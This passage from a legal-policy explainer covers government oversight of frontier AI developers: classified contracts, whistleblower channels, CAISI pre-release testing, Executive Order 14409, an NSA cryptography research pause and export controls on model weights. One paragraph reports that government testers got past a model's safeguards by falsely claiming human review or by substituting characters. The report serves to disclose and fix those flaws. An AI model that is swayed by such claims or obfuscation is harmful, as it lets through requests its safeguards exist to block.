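Federal law may still override some of these duties. In early 2026, JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* advised companies to assume that the California and New York laws remained fully in force, because a presidential order against state AI laws did not itself override them.

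### Investors and scientific papers

A Securities and Exchange Commission rule, 17 CFR 240.0-6, bars companies from including classified information in their filings. A company that omits such information must file a statement from the responsible agency that the information is classified or that its classification is still being decided.

The rule does not excuse a misleading half-truth. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the main anti-fraud rule, but that a statement omitting facts needed to make it accurate can. A developer that knows of a serious classified fault should avoid telling investors that its models have performed reliably for every customer. Someone with a clearance has to read the draft filing, because the company's ordinary securities lawyers cannot spot the problem.

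Scientific papers need similar checks. A contract's security specification normally requires the company to get government approval before releasing information about the contract, even if it is unclassified. Papers on commercial research don't need this approval if they use nothing from the contract, which the company can show with dated experiment records. A harder case is a cleared author who knows from classified tests that her paper's conclusion is wrong. She cannot publish that evidence, but she can ask her co-authors to limit the claim to the conditions they tested, or she can take her name off the paper.

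### Where an employee can take a classified concern

An employee can first raise a concern with a cleared manager or the facility security officer. If she doesn't trust them, she can call a federal agency's hotline. The company must tell all its staff that these hotlines exist. She should not describe classified details on an ordinary phone line, but the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, can arrange a secure way to receive them.

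The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 also gives employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors a lawful way to report an "urgent concern" to Congress, through an inspector general. The concern must involve a matter such as a serious abuse or a violation of law in an intelligence activity, and disagreements over policy do not count. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether the complaint is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not forward it accurately, the employee can approach the committees directly after giving notice and getting instructions on doing so securely.

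A cleared employee cannot give classified information to a journalist, an uncleared colleague or a state official. She also cannot show it to her own lawyer unless the government has authorised that lawyer to see it.

Employees' protection from retaliation depends on who their company's customer is. Under 10 U.S.C. 4701, employees of Pentagon contractors can report violations of law connected with a contract, or substantial dangers to public health or safety. If their employer punishes them for it, they can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general and later sue. The section does not cover disclosures about the activities of intelligence agencies, and it is unclear whether it applies to other transaction agreements, so a developer that wants its staff to speak up should put equivalent protection in its own policies.

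50 U.S.C. 3234 prohibits retaliation against intelligence contractors for lawful disclosures, but it leaves enforcement to the president and provides no clear right to sue. Another statute forbids officials to withdraw a clearance to punish a lawful disclosure, but appeals stay within the executive branch.

California's SB 53 also protects safety staff responsible for managing critical incidents when they report a catastrophic danger to "a federal authority", which should include an inspector general. But the law excludes lawful federal activity, so it is less useful for complaints about military operations. It also requires an anonymous internal channel whose reports go to officers and directors every quarter. Many officers and directors will have no clearance, so the company needs a second, secure channel and a warning on the ordinary form not to enter classified information.

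An engineer who quietly leaves a classified project may still draw attention, because if she no longer wants access to classified information, the company must report that and her reason to the government. The company must also report adverse information about cleared employees, and courts have protected companies from defamation claims over such reports. The industrial security rule forbids reports based on rumour, but a hostile manager could still use a report against a critic. A company can reduce this risk by having someone outside the critic's chain of command approve any report about an employee who has recently raised a concern.

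## Government testing and requests without a classified contract

A developer that turns down every classified contract may still have to deal with classified work. Government testers examine commercial models before release, sometimes with secret test questions, and officials can ask a company to delay a product or stop a line of research. Most of this is voluntary, so the company needs to know what it has agreed to and what would happen if it refused.

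### Testing agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first companies to sign agreements with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that these agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after public release, but did not provide for publishing the test results.

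On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently renegotiated theirs. CAISI therefore had agreements with all four developers that received Pentagon awards in July 2025. It had also completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, but that count is weak evidence that the tests change what companies release. The best public example of a test leading to changes is an earlier one of Anthropic's safeguards. Testers bypassed them by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text, and Anthropic fixed both weaknesses.

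Developers sometimes give CAISI a version of a model with reduced safeguards, because when a commercial model refuses to write a cyberattack, testers can't tell whether it is capable of writing one. This version is more dangerous than the commercial model, so the developer should agree with CAISI in writing on who may use it, where the copies are and when CAISI will delete them.

The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret knowledge of how foreign hackers work. The results may then be classified, and a company without cleared staff could not see them.

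CAISI cannot stop a model's release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported in May that officials were not blocking releases, although their reviews could still influence when and how models came out. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and its leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his post as director after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. A developer should therefore make sure its confidentiality terms still apply if another agency takes over CAISI's work.

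### Executive Order 14409

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May 2026 but called off the ceremony at the last minute. Several technology executives had reportedly objected to the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft would have given the government up to 90 days of early access to the most capable models, and some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

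The White House order told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Section 3 describes how it should work:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. Agencies measure the model's hacking skills with a classified benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The NSA director decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
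3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If a developer plans to give a covered model to selected banks and utilities on 1 March 2027, government access could begin on 30 January. If the partners then test the model for a month, the public gets it in April. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage may last or how long the NSA director may take to decide whether the model is covered. A developer should therefore ask for that decision while the model is still in training.

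Section 3 of the order does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. But this limit applies only to that section, and Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export powers against two Anthropic models. HSF Kramer points out that Anthropic had already given the government a preview and worked with it to reduce the risks. Voluntary review evidently does not protect a company from compulsory measures.

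Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If the reviewers overran the 30 days, the developer could stop giving them access, but it could not sue them for breaking the order.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it sets up significant government processes, including the classified benchmarks and the review window. The Congressional Research Service says the order could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would create a target for attackers. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so the order provides no review for a model whose main danger is biological.

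### The framework from August onward

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline and kept it private. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met with the administration to discuss it, but the White House announced no agreement, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. Conner said in mid-October that the administration had still not published it.

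The press has reported a few of the framework's contents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly read a draft and sent joint comments. They asked to keep running A/B tests, in which a company compares versions of a model, without government interference, and the White House agreed. Otherwise, officials might have treated each experimental version as a new model to review. The framework also reportedly excludes open models, which is strange because a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas it can withdraw one it runs on its own servers.

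Five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask for a public framework. They asked which agencies decide that a model is a national security risk, whether independent experts take part and how a developer can appeal. They also argued that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models.

Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable because developers could otherwise train their models to pass it. That does not justify secrecy about the time limits, the names of the deciding officials or the right to appeal. Companies that helped edit the draft know some of these rules, but a smaller competitor may not.

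Developers also have commercial reasons to join. Campus Technology lists procurement, research funding, classified deployments and export controls among the ways the government can persuade them. Tucker reported in August that large technology companies were proposing safety measures partly to keep their federal contracts.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In late June 2026, news outlets reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, giving it first to a small group of approved organisations while officials looked into security concerns. HSF Kramer, which summarised the reports, said the discussions involved officials responsible for cybersecurity and technology policy, and that few details were available.

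The reports appeared on 25 June, more than five weeks before the framework was due, so the request came before officials had finished the rules for such a review. It also came about two weeks after Anthropic received its export letter. OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might lead to a similar letter, whether or not anyone said so.

Companies also stage releases for their own reasons. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber functions at first. The article does not attribute that decision to the government. Customers waiting for access would have trouble telling a delay the company chose from one officials requested, so a developer that wants the public to trust its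 safety decisions should say when officials asked for a delay.

### Cryptography research in late 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic was publishing its cryptographic findings openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used a Claude model to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

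VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 2 December, the NSA (2026) told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. The announcement referred to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed about "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The government's two statements that day seemed to conflict. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three federal bodies found no "immediate and widespread threat" in a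 joint statement (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*).

Both could be true. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). A military plan that must stay secret for 20 years is at risk if somebody stores a copy today, even if nobody can read it yet.

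The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to a summary of the report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also asked them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with it. The request was several weeks old by then.

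Anthropic and OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the federal post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 instead of several years later, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. But they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which reads like an objection to a long pause.

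VandeHei wrote in Axios on 6 December that the administration had asked the companies to pause, that it was unclear whether all of them did, and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He said this was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He added that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but he did not name them or explain what legal power it had used. He nevertheless considered the arrangement smart and proactive.

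Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, went further the next day. Both sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the NSA's request. Google's research had come nearly to a standstill in November, and one of the sources said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA was now considering three restrictions and had shared its proposals with the companies:

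- People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get the first look at significant findings.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies carry out such work and "who sees what when". According to Barrett, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, saying on 8 December that it was not slowing AI.

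| Claim | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two companies found weaknesses and reported them to the government | Confirmed by the companies and reflected in the NSA's announcement |
| The companies consulted officials on what to disclose and when | Confirmed by the companies |
| The NSA asked for a pause in research | Reported by several outlets, disputed by the NSA |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused | Reported by Reuters from unnamed sources; Axios was unsure that all did |
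| The NSA is considering clearances and a right to see findings first | Reported by Reuters from unnamed sources |
| The administration rejected or pulled back several models | Reported by Axios, without naming a model |

The NSA probably asked the companies, in some form, to hold back. Three news organisations reported such a request, the companies didn't deny it when they had an obvious chance to, and Altman defended the government's role. However, the outlets may have shared sources, and the companies and the NSA may disagree about whether advice to go slowly counts as a request to pause.

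### Cooperation or unpublished regulation

The first argument for cooperation is that the danger was real enough for two competing companies and the NSA to warn about it publicly. According to VandeHei, the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies expected, so it does not seem to have withheld the findings for its own use. After the announcement, Google and Mozilla sped up their move to stronger encryption. The price of bitcoin also fell sharply, which shows why the parties wanted to coordinate the timing.

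Security researchers have long made similar arrangements. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and withholds the details, often for 90 days, while the maker fixes it. But this custom delays publication, while the research normally continues. Pausing research also stops the company from finding the next weakness, which a foreign laboratory may find first.

Geo News quotes the security expert Christopher Soghoian, who said there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and apply to cryptography, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, found that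 industry and independent experts also worried that controls on research would harm national security.

A clearance requirement would also exclude many of the people best able to do the work, because non-citizens cannot get ordinary clearances. The other Reuters source said some foreign cryptographers feared losing access to their own results. An official would first need a legal basis for classifying those results, since a company's own discoveries usually fall outside the classification system.

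The NSA has a conflict of interest too, because it both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. A right to see every finding first would let it choose which weaknesses to report and which to exploit. Its conduct in December is reassuring but is only one case, and the public does not know whether the companies reported other weaknesses that remain secret.

The NSA has worked under published rules before. After its disputes with academic cryptographers in the late 1970s, a group convened by the American Council on Education proposed in 1981 that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The NSA would define the subjects narrowly, reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements. George Davida, a group member whose cipher patent the government had briefly sealed, dissented because he opposed any such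 restraint. Still, the proposal shows that an agency can keep its technical reasons secret while telling researchers what to expect.

It is fair to say that the companies and the government cooperated on the December disclosure. If there was also an open-ended research pause, it would be hard to call that cooperation, because companies that depend on the government for contracts and export licences cannot easily refuse. The danger may have justified a short pause, but the government could have stated its length and legal basis without revealing anything about the mathematics.

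### Checklist for a company that receives a request

A company should settle five points before it agrees to delay a release or stop research:

- **Authority.** Ask which statute, order or contract clause the official relies on, and whether compliance is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 cannot be the basis for a compulsory delay.
- **Form.** Ask for the request in writing from a named official. If it comes by telephone, send back a written summary the same day and invite corrections. If the details are classified, have a cleared employee receive them over an approved channel.
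- **Scope.** Establish which models, research topics and countries the request covers, and whether it restricts research, publication, internal use or sales. "Pause cryptography" could stop the company from testing its own defences.
- **Duration.** Get an end date. If the official won't give one, offer a fixed period, such as 30 days, after which the company will resume unless both sides agree to an extension.
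- **Who may be told.** Ask whether directors, safety staff, outside lawyers, investors and foreign employees may know. If the official says that they may not, ask for the legal basis of that restriction.

The company should also record whether the official mentioned contracts, export licences or other consequences of refusal. Lawyers will want that record if a voluntary pause leads to a dispute.

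## Working out what export law covers

An official who asks a company to hold back a model may be able to enforce the request through export law. The company should therefore work out in advance which of its files, services and conversations the law covers. It can take the questions in this order:

1. Is the item military? If it is on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of military items, ITAR applies and the EAR do not.
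2. If not, is it subject to the EAR? They cover nearly everything in the United States and most American items abroad. They do not cover published information, or items that another agency controls, such as some nuclear technology.
3. Which entry on the Commerce Control List describes it? Each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Lawyers call an item that is subject to the EAR but fits no entry "EAR99".
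4. Where is it going? The entry gives the reasons for control, and a chart shows which countries require a licence for each reason. EAR99 items can go to most countries without one.
5. Who will receive it? The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that need a licence even for many ordinary items.
6. What will they use it for? The exporter may need a licence if it knows the item will help to make missiles or chemical weapons, or will serve military intelligence in a country such as China or Russia.

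The last two questions are the most important for commercial models, because few entries on the list describe them.

Under the EAR, software and technology are published when the public can get them and is free to pass them on. A model whose weights anyone may download and share is therefore probably outside the EAR. A closed model on a public website is not published, since customers can use it but never receive the weights. The status of a model is less clear when a company calls it open but limits who may redistribute it. The EAR also exclude fundamental research that scientists intend to share broadly, but a developer that keeps its training methods secret cannot rely on this exclusion.

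### Exports at home and abroad

Sending an item out of the United States is an export, whether it goes by ship or over the internet. If a company shares controlled source code or technology with a foreign person who is already in the country, the law counts that as an export too, called a deemed export. It can happen through a conversation or a glance at a screen.

US citizens, green-card holders and people with refugee status or asylum are not foreign persons under these rules. So a green-card holder who cannot get an ordinary clearance can still work on export-controlled technology without a licence. For everyone else, the EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while ITAR counts every citizenship the person has held. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen is Canadian under the EAR, but both Chinese and Canadian under ITAR.

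A deemed export needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the person's country would need one. Employers have to consider this early, because they must certify in an H-1B visa petition whether they need an export licence for the worker.

The Export Control Reform Act uses "technology" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, to mean information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a commodity, software or other technology, as Mayer Brown explains. Information therefore counts as technology only in relation to some other item, and it is hard to say what that item is for a general-purpose model. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Weights resemble object code in that people cannot read them, and if the law treats them that way, giving a foreign engineer in California access to the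 file is not a deemed export. In 2025 Commerce instead put weights in the technology group of its control list, but it has since deleted that entry, so it is again unclear how the law classifies them.

Storing unclassified files abroad does not count as an export if the company uses end-to-end encryption that meets the government's standard, keeps the keys from third parties, and does not intentionally store the files in Russia or an arms-embargoed country such as China. This is useful for backups but not for running a model abroad, because the server has to decrypt the weights first.

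### When a model becomes a military item

ITAR controls technical data and defence services as well as weapons. Technical data is mainly the information required to design, build, operate, repair or modify a military item. The term also includes software directly related to such an item, classified information about it, and inventions under a secrecy order. A defence service is help given to a foreign person in designing, making, repairing or using a military item. Training foreign forces also counts. A company may need approval for a defence service even if its staff share only public information.

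Under ITAR, the intended use after export is not by itself a factor, so the commercial weights of a general model (case A) normally remain under the EAR even if soldiers use the model. Adaptation (case B) can change this. If the developer tunes a model to work with a gun's fire-control system, the result may be software directly related to a military item. If the training documents contain technical data about a missile, the weights may be able to reproduce it.

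Classified data can bring a model under ITAR even when no weapon is involved. Category XVII of the Munitions List covers classified articles and technical data not listed in any other category. If officials decide that weights tuned on Secret intelligence reports are classified, ITAR probably controls the export of those weights.

Pentagon funding can have a similar effect, because some categories cover equipment in development that the Pentagon pays for, unless the contract identifies it as being for both civil and military use. These entries may not cover a model supplied without equipment, but a developer should still ask for the contract to state both uses.

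A company that makes military items must register with the State Department even if it never exports anything. Its foreign staff may need licences to work on the project, and the department's policy is to refuse them for Chinese nationals. Foreign products that contain an ITAR item remain subject to American export controls wherever they go. This is another reason to keep an adapter separate from the base weights, since merging them could bring the whole file under ITAR. If the developer cannot tell which rules apply, it can ask the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" decision, and should treat the item as military until it gets one.

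Classified exports have additional rules. A company must apply to the State Department on form DSP-85, and the foreign recipient must promise in writing not to pass the item on. The US government must also decide that the recipient's country may have the information. The transfer then normally goes through government channels under the industrial security rule, so a company with a licence to share a Secret model with Britain still could not simply send the file to a British contractor.

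### The rise and end of the control on model weights

For a time, the Commerce Control List had an entry for model weights, numbered 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export office, created it in the last week of the Biden administration through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) estimated that this was about double the computing used to train the most advanced models at the time, so no existing model was covered.

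An exporter would have needed a licence to send the weights to any country. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 close allies would have been exempt if they stored the weights securely outside the arms-embargoed countries. BIS would normally have refused licences to everyone else. Permanent regular employees of companies from the United States or those allies could have worked with the weights without a deemed export licence. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American export controls.

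BIS used the number of computing operations in training as a stand-in for a model's capability. That number is easy to measure, but it becomes a less accurate guide as training methods improve. A closed model was exempt from the control if it took less training than would be needed to match the best open model, so the effective threshold could rise as open models improved. A closed model built on an open one was covered only if the developer added more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. For example, a closed model made by adding 2 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 10^26 would not have been controlled.

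The entry did not cover open weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil, but could have published them for everyone without one. This exclusion is defensible if the aim is to keep an advantage over foreign rivals, since developers rarely want to give away valuable weights. It makes less sense if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

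Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The announcement was only a press release, and in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine its legal status, according to Pillsbury. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that the rule's text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026. The regulations therefore still contained a control on model weights when Commerce wrote to Anthropic that June, but the department relied on other powers.

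*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published and brought into force on 19 November, "formally rescinds" the regulations implementing the AI Diffusion Rule. Its summary states that BIS never enforced them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed ECCN 4E091. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, lists the related deletions, including the definition of "model weights" and the control on models trained abroad.

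No entry on the list now specifically covers model weights, but this does not exempt them from the EAR. The last three questions still apply to unpublished weights in the United States, and BIS can require a licence by writing to a single company. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also set technical thresholds and put models that exceed them in 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items.

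### What the November rule controls instead

In the new rule, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where others write AI, because Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced the term. Readers who search for "artificial intelligence" may therefore miss most of the rule. "Advanced SI semiconductors" are advanced AI chips, and the change in wording does not limit the rule to systems that outperform people.

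The new controls concern chips and data centres. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, or to their subsidiaries. The requirement applies if the data centre provides these companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. Perkins Coie equated 790 million units with about 50,000 high-end chips in early 2025, so the limit equals roughly 760 of those chips.

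Linked data centres count together, according to Morrison Foerster, and the control still applies if a data centre takes on such customers after it has the chips. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter files reports.

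The rule affects a frontier developer mainly as a buyer or renter of chips abroad. If the developer also serves Chinese-owned customers from an overseas data centre, it should ask BIS whether answering those customers' queries counts as providing computing power. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027.

### Whether remote use is an export

A foreign customer who queries a model in Virginia receives text but no weights. For years Commerce held that such use is not an export. A 2009 advisory opinion concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. Another opinion in 2011 dealt with cloud companies' foreign administrators, and one in 2014 reaffirmed the position. The conditions, as summarised in the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), are that the customer cannot download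 the software and does not receive code, a software licence key or controlled technology.

In June 2026 the department took the opposite view in a letter to Anthropic, treating access through a programming interface as a "release" under export law. Mayer Brown pointed out that the three older opinions were still on the BIS website. The department cited its power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule on military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The military intelligence rule is a poor fit for a requirement that covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown also noted that the letter did not identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use, which the definition of technology seems to require.

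Commerce's concern was that users could get dangerous help with hacking, which can cause harm even if the weights are never transferred. A model also differs from the cloud services in the older opinions, because a cloud provider usually runs the customer's own calculation, whereas a model may supply knowledge the customer lacked. If an answer contains unpublished instructions for making a controlled item, sending it abroad could be an export of technology even under the old view. But this argument applies only to answers like that and does not justify treating every query as an export.

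Congress has considered giving the department clearer authority. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on 12 January 2026 by a vote of 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its definition covers even negligent access, but the bill leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged. The think tank IAPS notes in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the bill could affect how BIS treats access to AI models as well as chips.

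Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026) and the bill tracker PolicySoup, and there is no sign of a Senate vote since.

Two weeks after the June letter, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, wrote that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreign adversaries train models on American chips remotely. This weakens the department's position only somewhat, because supporters of a bill have a reason to stress gaps in existing law, and Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency already has. The older view is still the better reading of the law for an ordinary query, but a developer cannot rely on it completely, since the department has shown that it will act on the other view.

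The November rule largely avoids the dispute because BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips, not to the remote user. BIS had tried a similar approach in January 2026, when it made licences for some chip exports to China depend on the recipient screening out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). Wiley concludes that the November rule materially narrows the older opinions but does not entirely overturn them.

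### Four items worked through

Suppose a developer wants to copy a closed commercial model's weights to a customer's data centre in Ireland. The model is not military and its weights are unpublished, so they are subject to the EAR. Now that 4E091 is gone, they are probably EAR99, unless the developer specially designed the model for something on the list, such as controlling hacking tools. Ireland does not normally require a licence for EAR99 items. The developer still has to check the customer, its owners and its plans for the model. It should also check the current status of the rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, because BIS had suspended that rule only until November 2026. If these checks find no problem, the developer can send the weights without a licence. This is surprising, because the customer then holds the entire model, while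 Commerce objected in June to foreigners receiving only a model's answers.

In the next example, a customer in Canada asks a model hosted in Virginia to find flaws in some code. Under the older opinions this is not an export, and the developer needs no licence if it has not received a letter about that model. The customer's identity still matters, because sanctions law restricts services to some countries and people. The EAR separately bar Americans from supporting certain weapons programmes and foreign military-intelligence bodies, even when they transfer no controlled item. A developer should therefore screen accounts, and it should also filter answers that could contain controlled technology. If its staff help a foreign army use the model with its artillery, they may be providing a defence service.

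When an engineer in San Francisco explains her work to a Chinese colleague on an H-1B visa, whether the conversation needs an export licence depends on what she describes. If she describes how the company schedules its training runs, the information is probably EAR99 and the conversation needs no licence. If she describes unpublished methods for making an advanced chip, the conversation may be a deemed export to China that needs one. If she describes a model tuned for a missile, ITAR applies and the State Department would almost certainly refuse a licence. A green card would remove the need for an export licence in all three cases, but it would not entitle her colleague to hear anything classified. The company can reduce mistakes by marking controlled projects and listing who may attend their meetings, so that the engineer does not have to guess her colleague's legal status.

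Finally, the developer adapts its model to rank targets for an artillery system, using Secret data from the US Army. ITAR probably covers the adapter both as software directly related to a weapon and as a classified article. Supplying it to the Army at a base in Texas is not an export, but the developer must register with the State Department and must not give foreign engineers access to the technical data without authorisation. To sell the adapter to Poland later, the developer would need a licence for a classified export, a US government decision to disclose the information, and a transfer through government channels. It could instead offer Poland the unadapted commercial model under the EAR. But if its engineers then helped the Polish army tune that model for artillery, their help would be a defence service, and the developer would need State Department approval before they began.

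## What export controls do to the company and for it

The Commerce Department has publicly used export controls against commercial AI models only once, in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Although the controls lasted 18 days and no court ruled on them, they are the best evidence of how controlled status harms and benefits a developer.

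### From the first letter to the last

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the company received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce uses these letters to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for specified exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to particular Chinese customers, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

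| Date | What Commerce required | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | A licence before any foreign person could have either model, including Anthropic's own staff | Switched both models off for everyone |
| 26 June | No licence for Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's; no change for Fable 5 | Began restoring Mythos 5 to approved US organisations |
| 30 June | No licence for either model | Announced the return of Fable 5 |
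| 1 July | No new requirement | Restored access to Fable 5 |

The letters and Anthropic's statements both give this order of events. Mayer Brown puts the second letter one week after the first, but the letters are dated two weeks apart. HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic has said only that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

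Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the first letter as an order to suspend access by "any foreign national". The letter formally imposed a licence requirement, and the legal term "foreign person" excludes green-card holders. These distinctions made little practical difference on a Friday evening, because nobody could get licences for a product with hundreds of millions of users or identify the green-card holders among them.

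Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, in which Lutnick cited "significant progress" and kept the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. The letter let Anthropic's foreign engineers use Mythos 5 again, but they still needed a licence for Fable 5, even though it is the same model with more safeguards.

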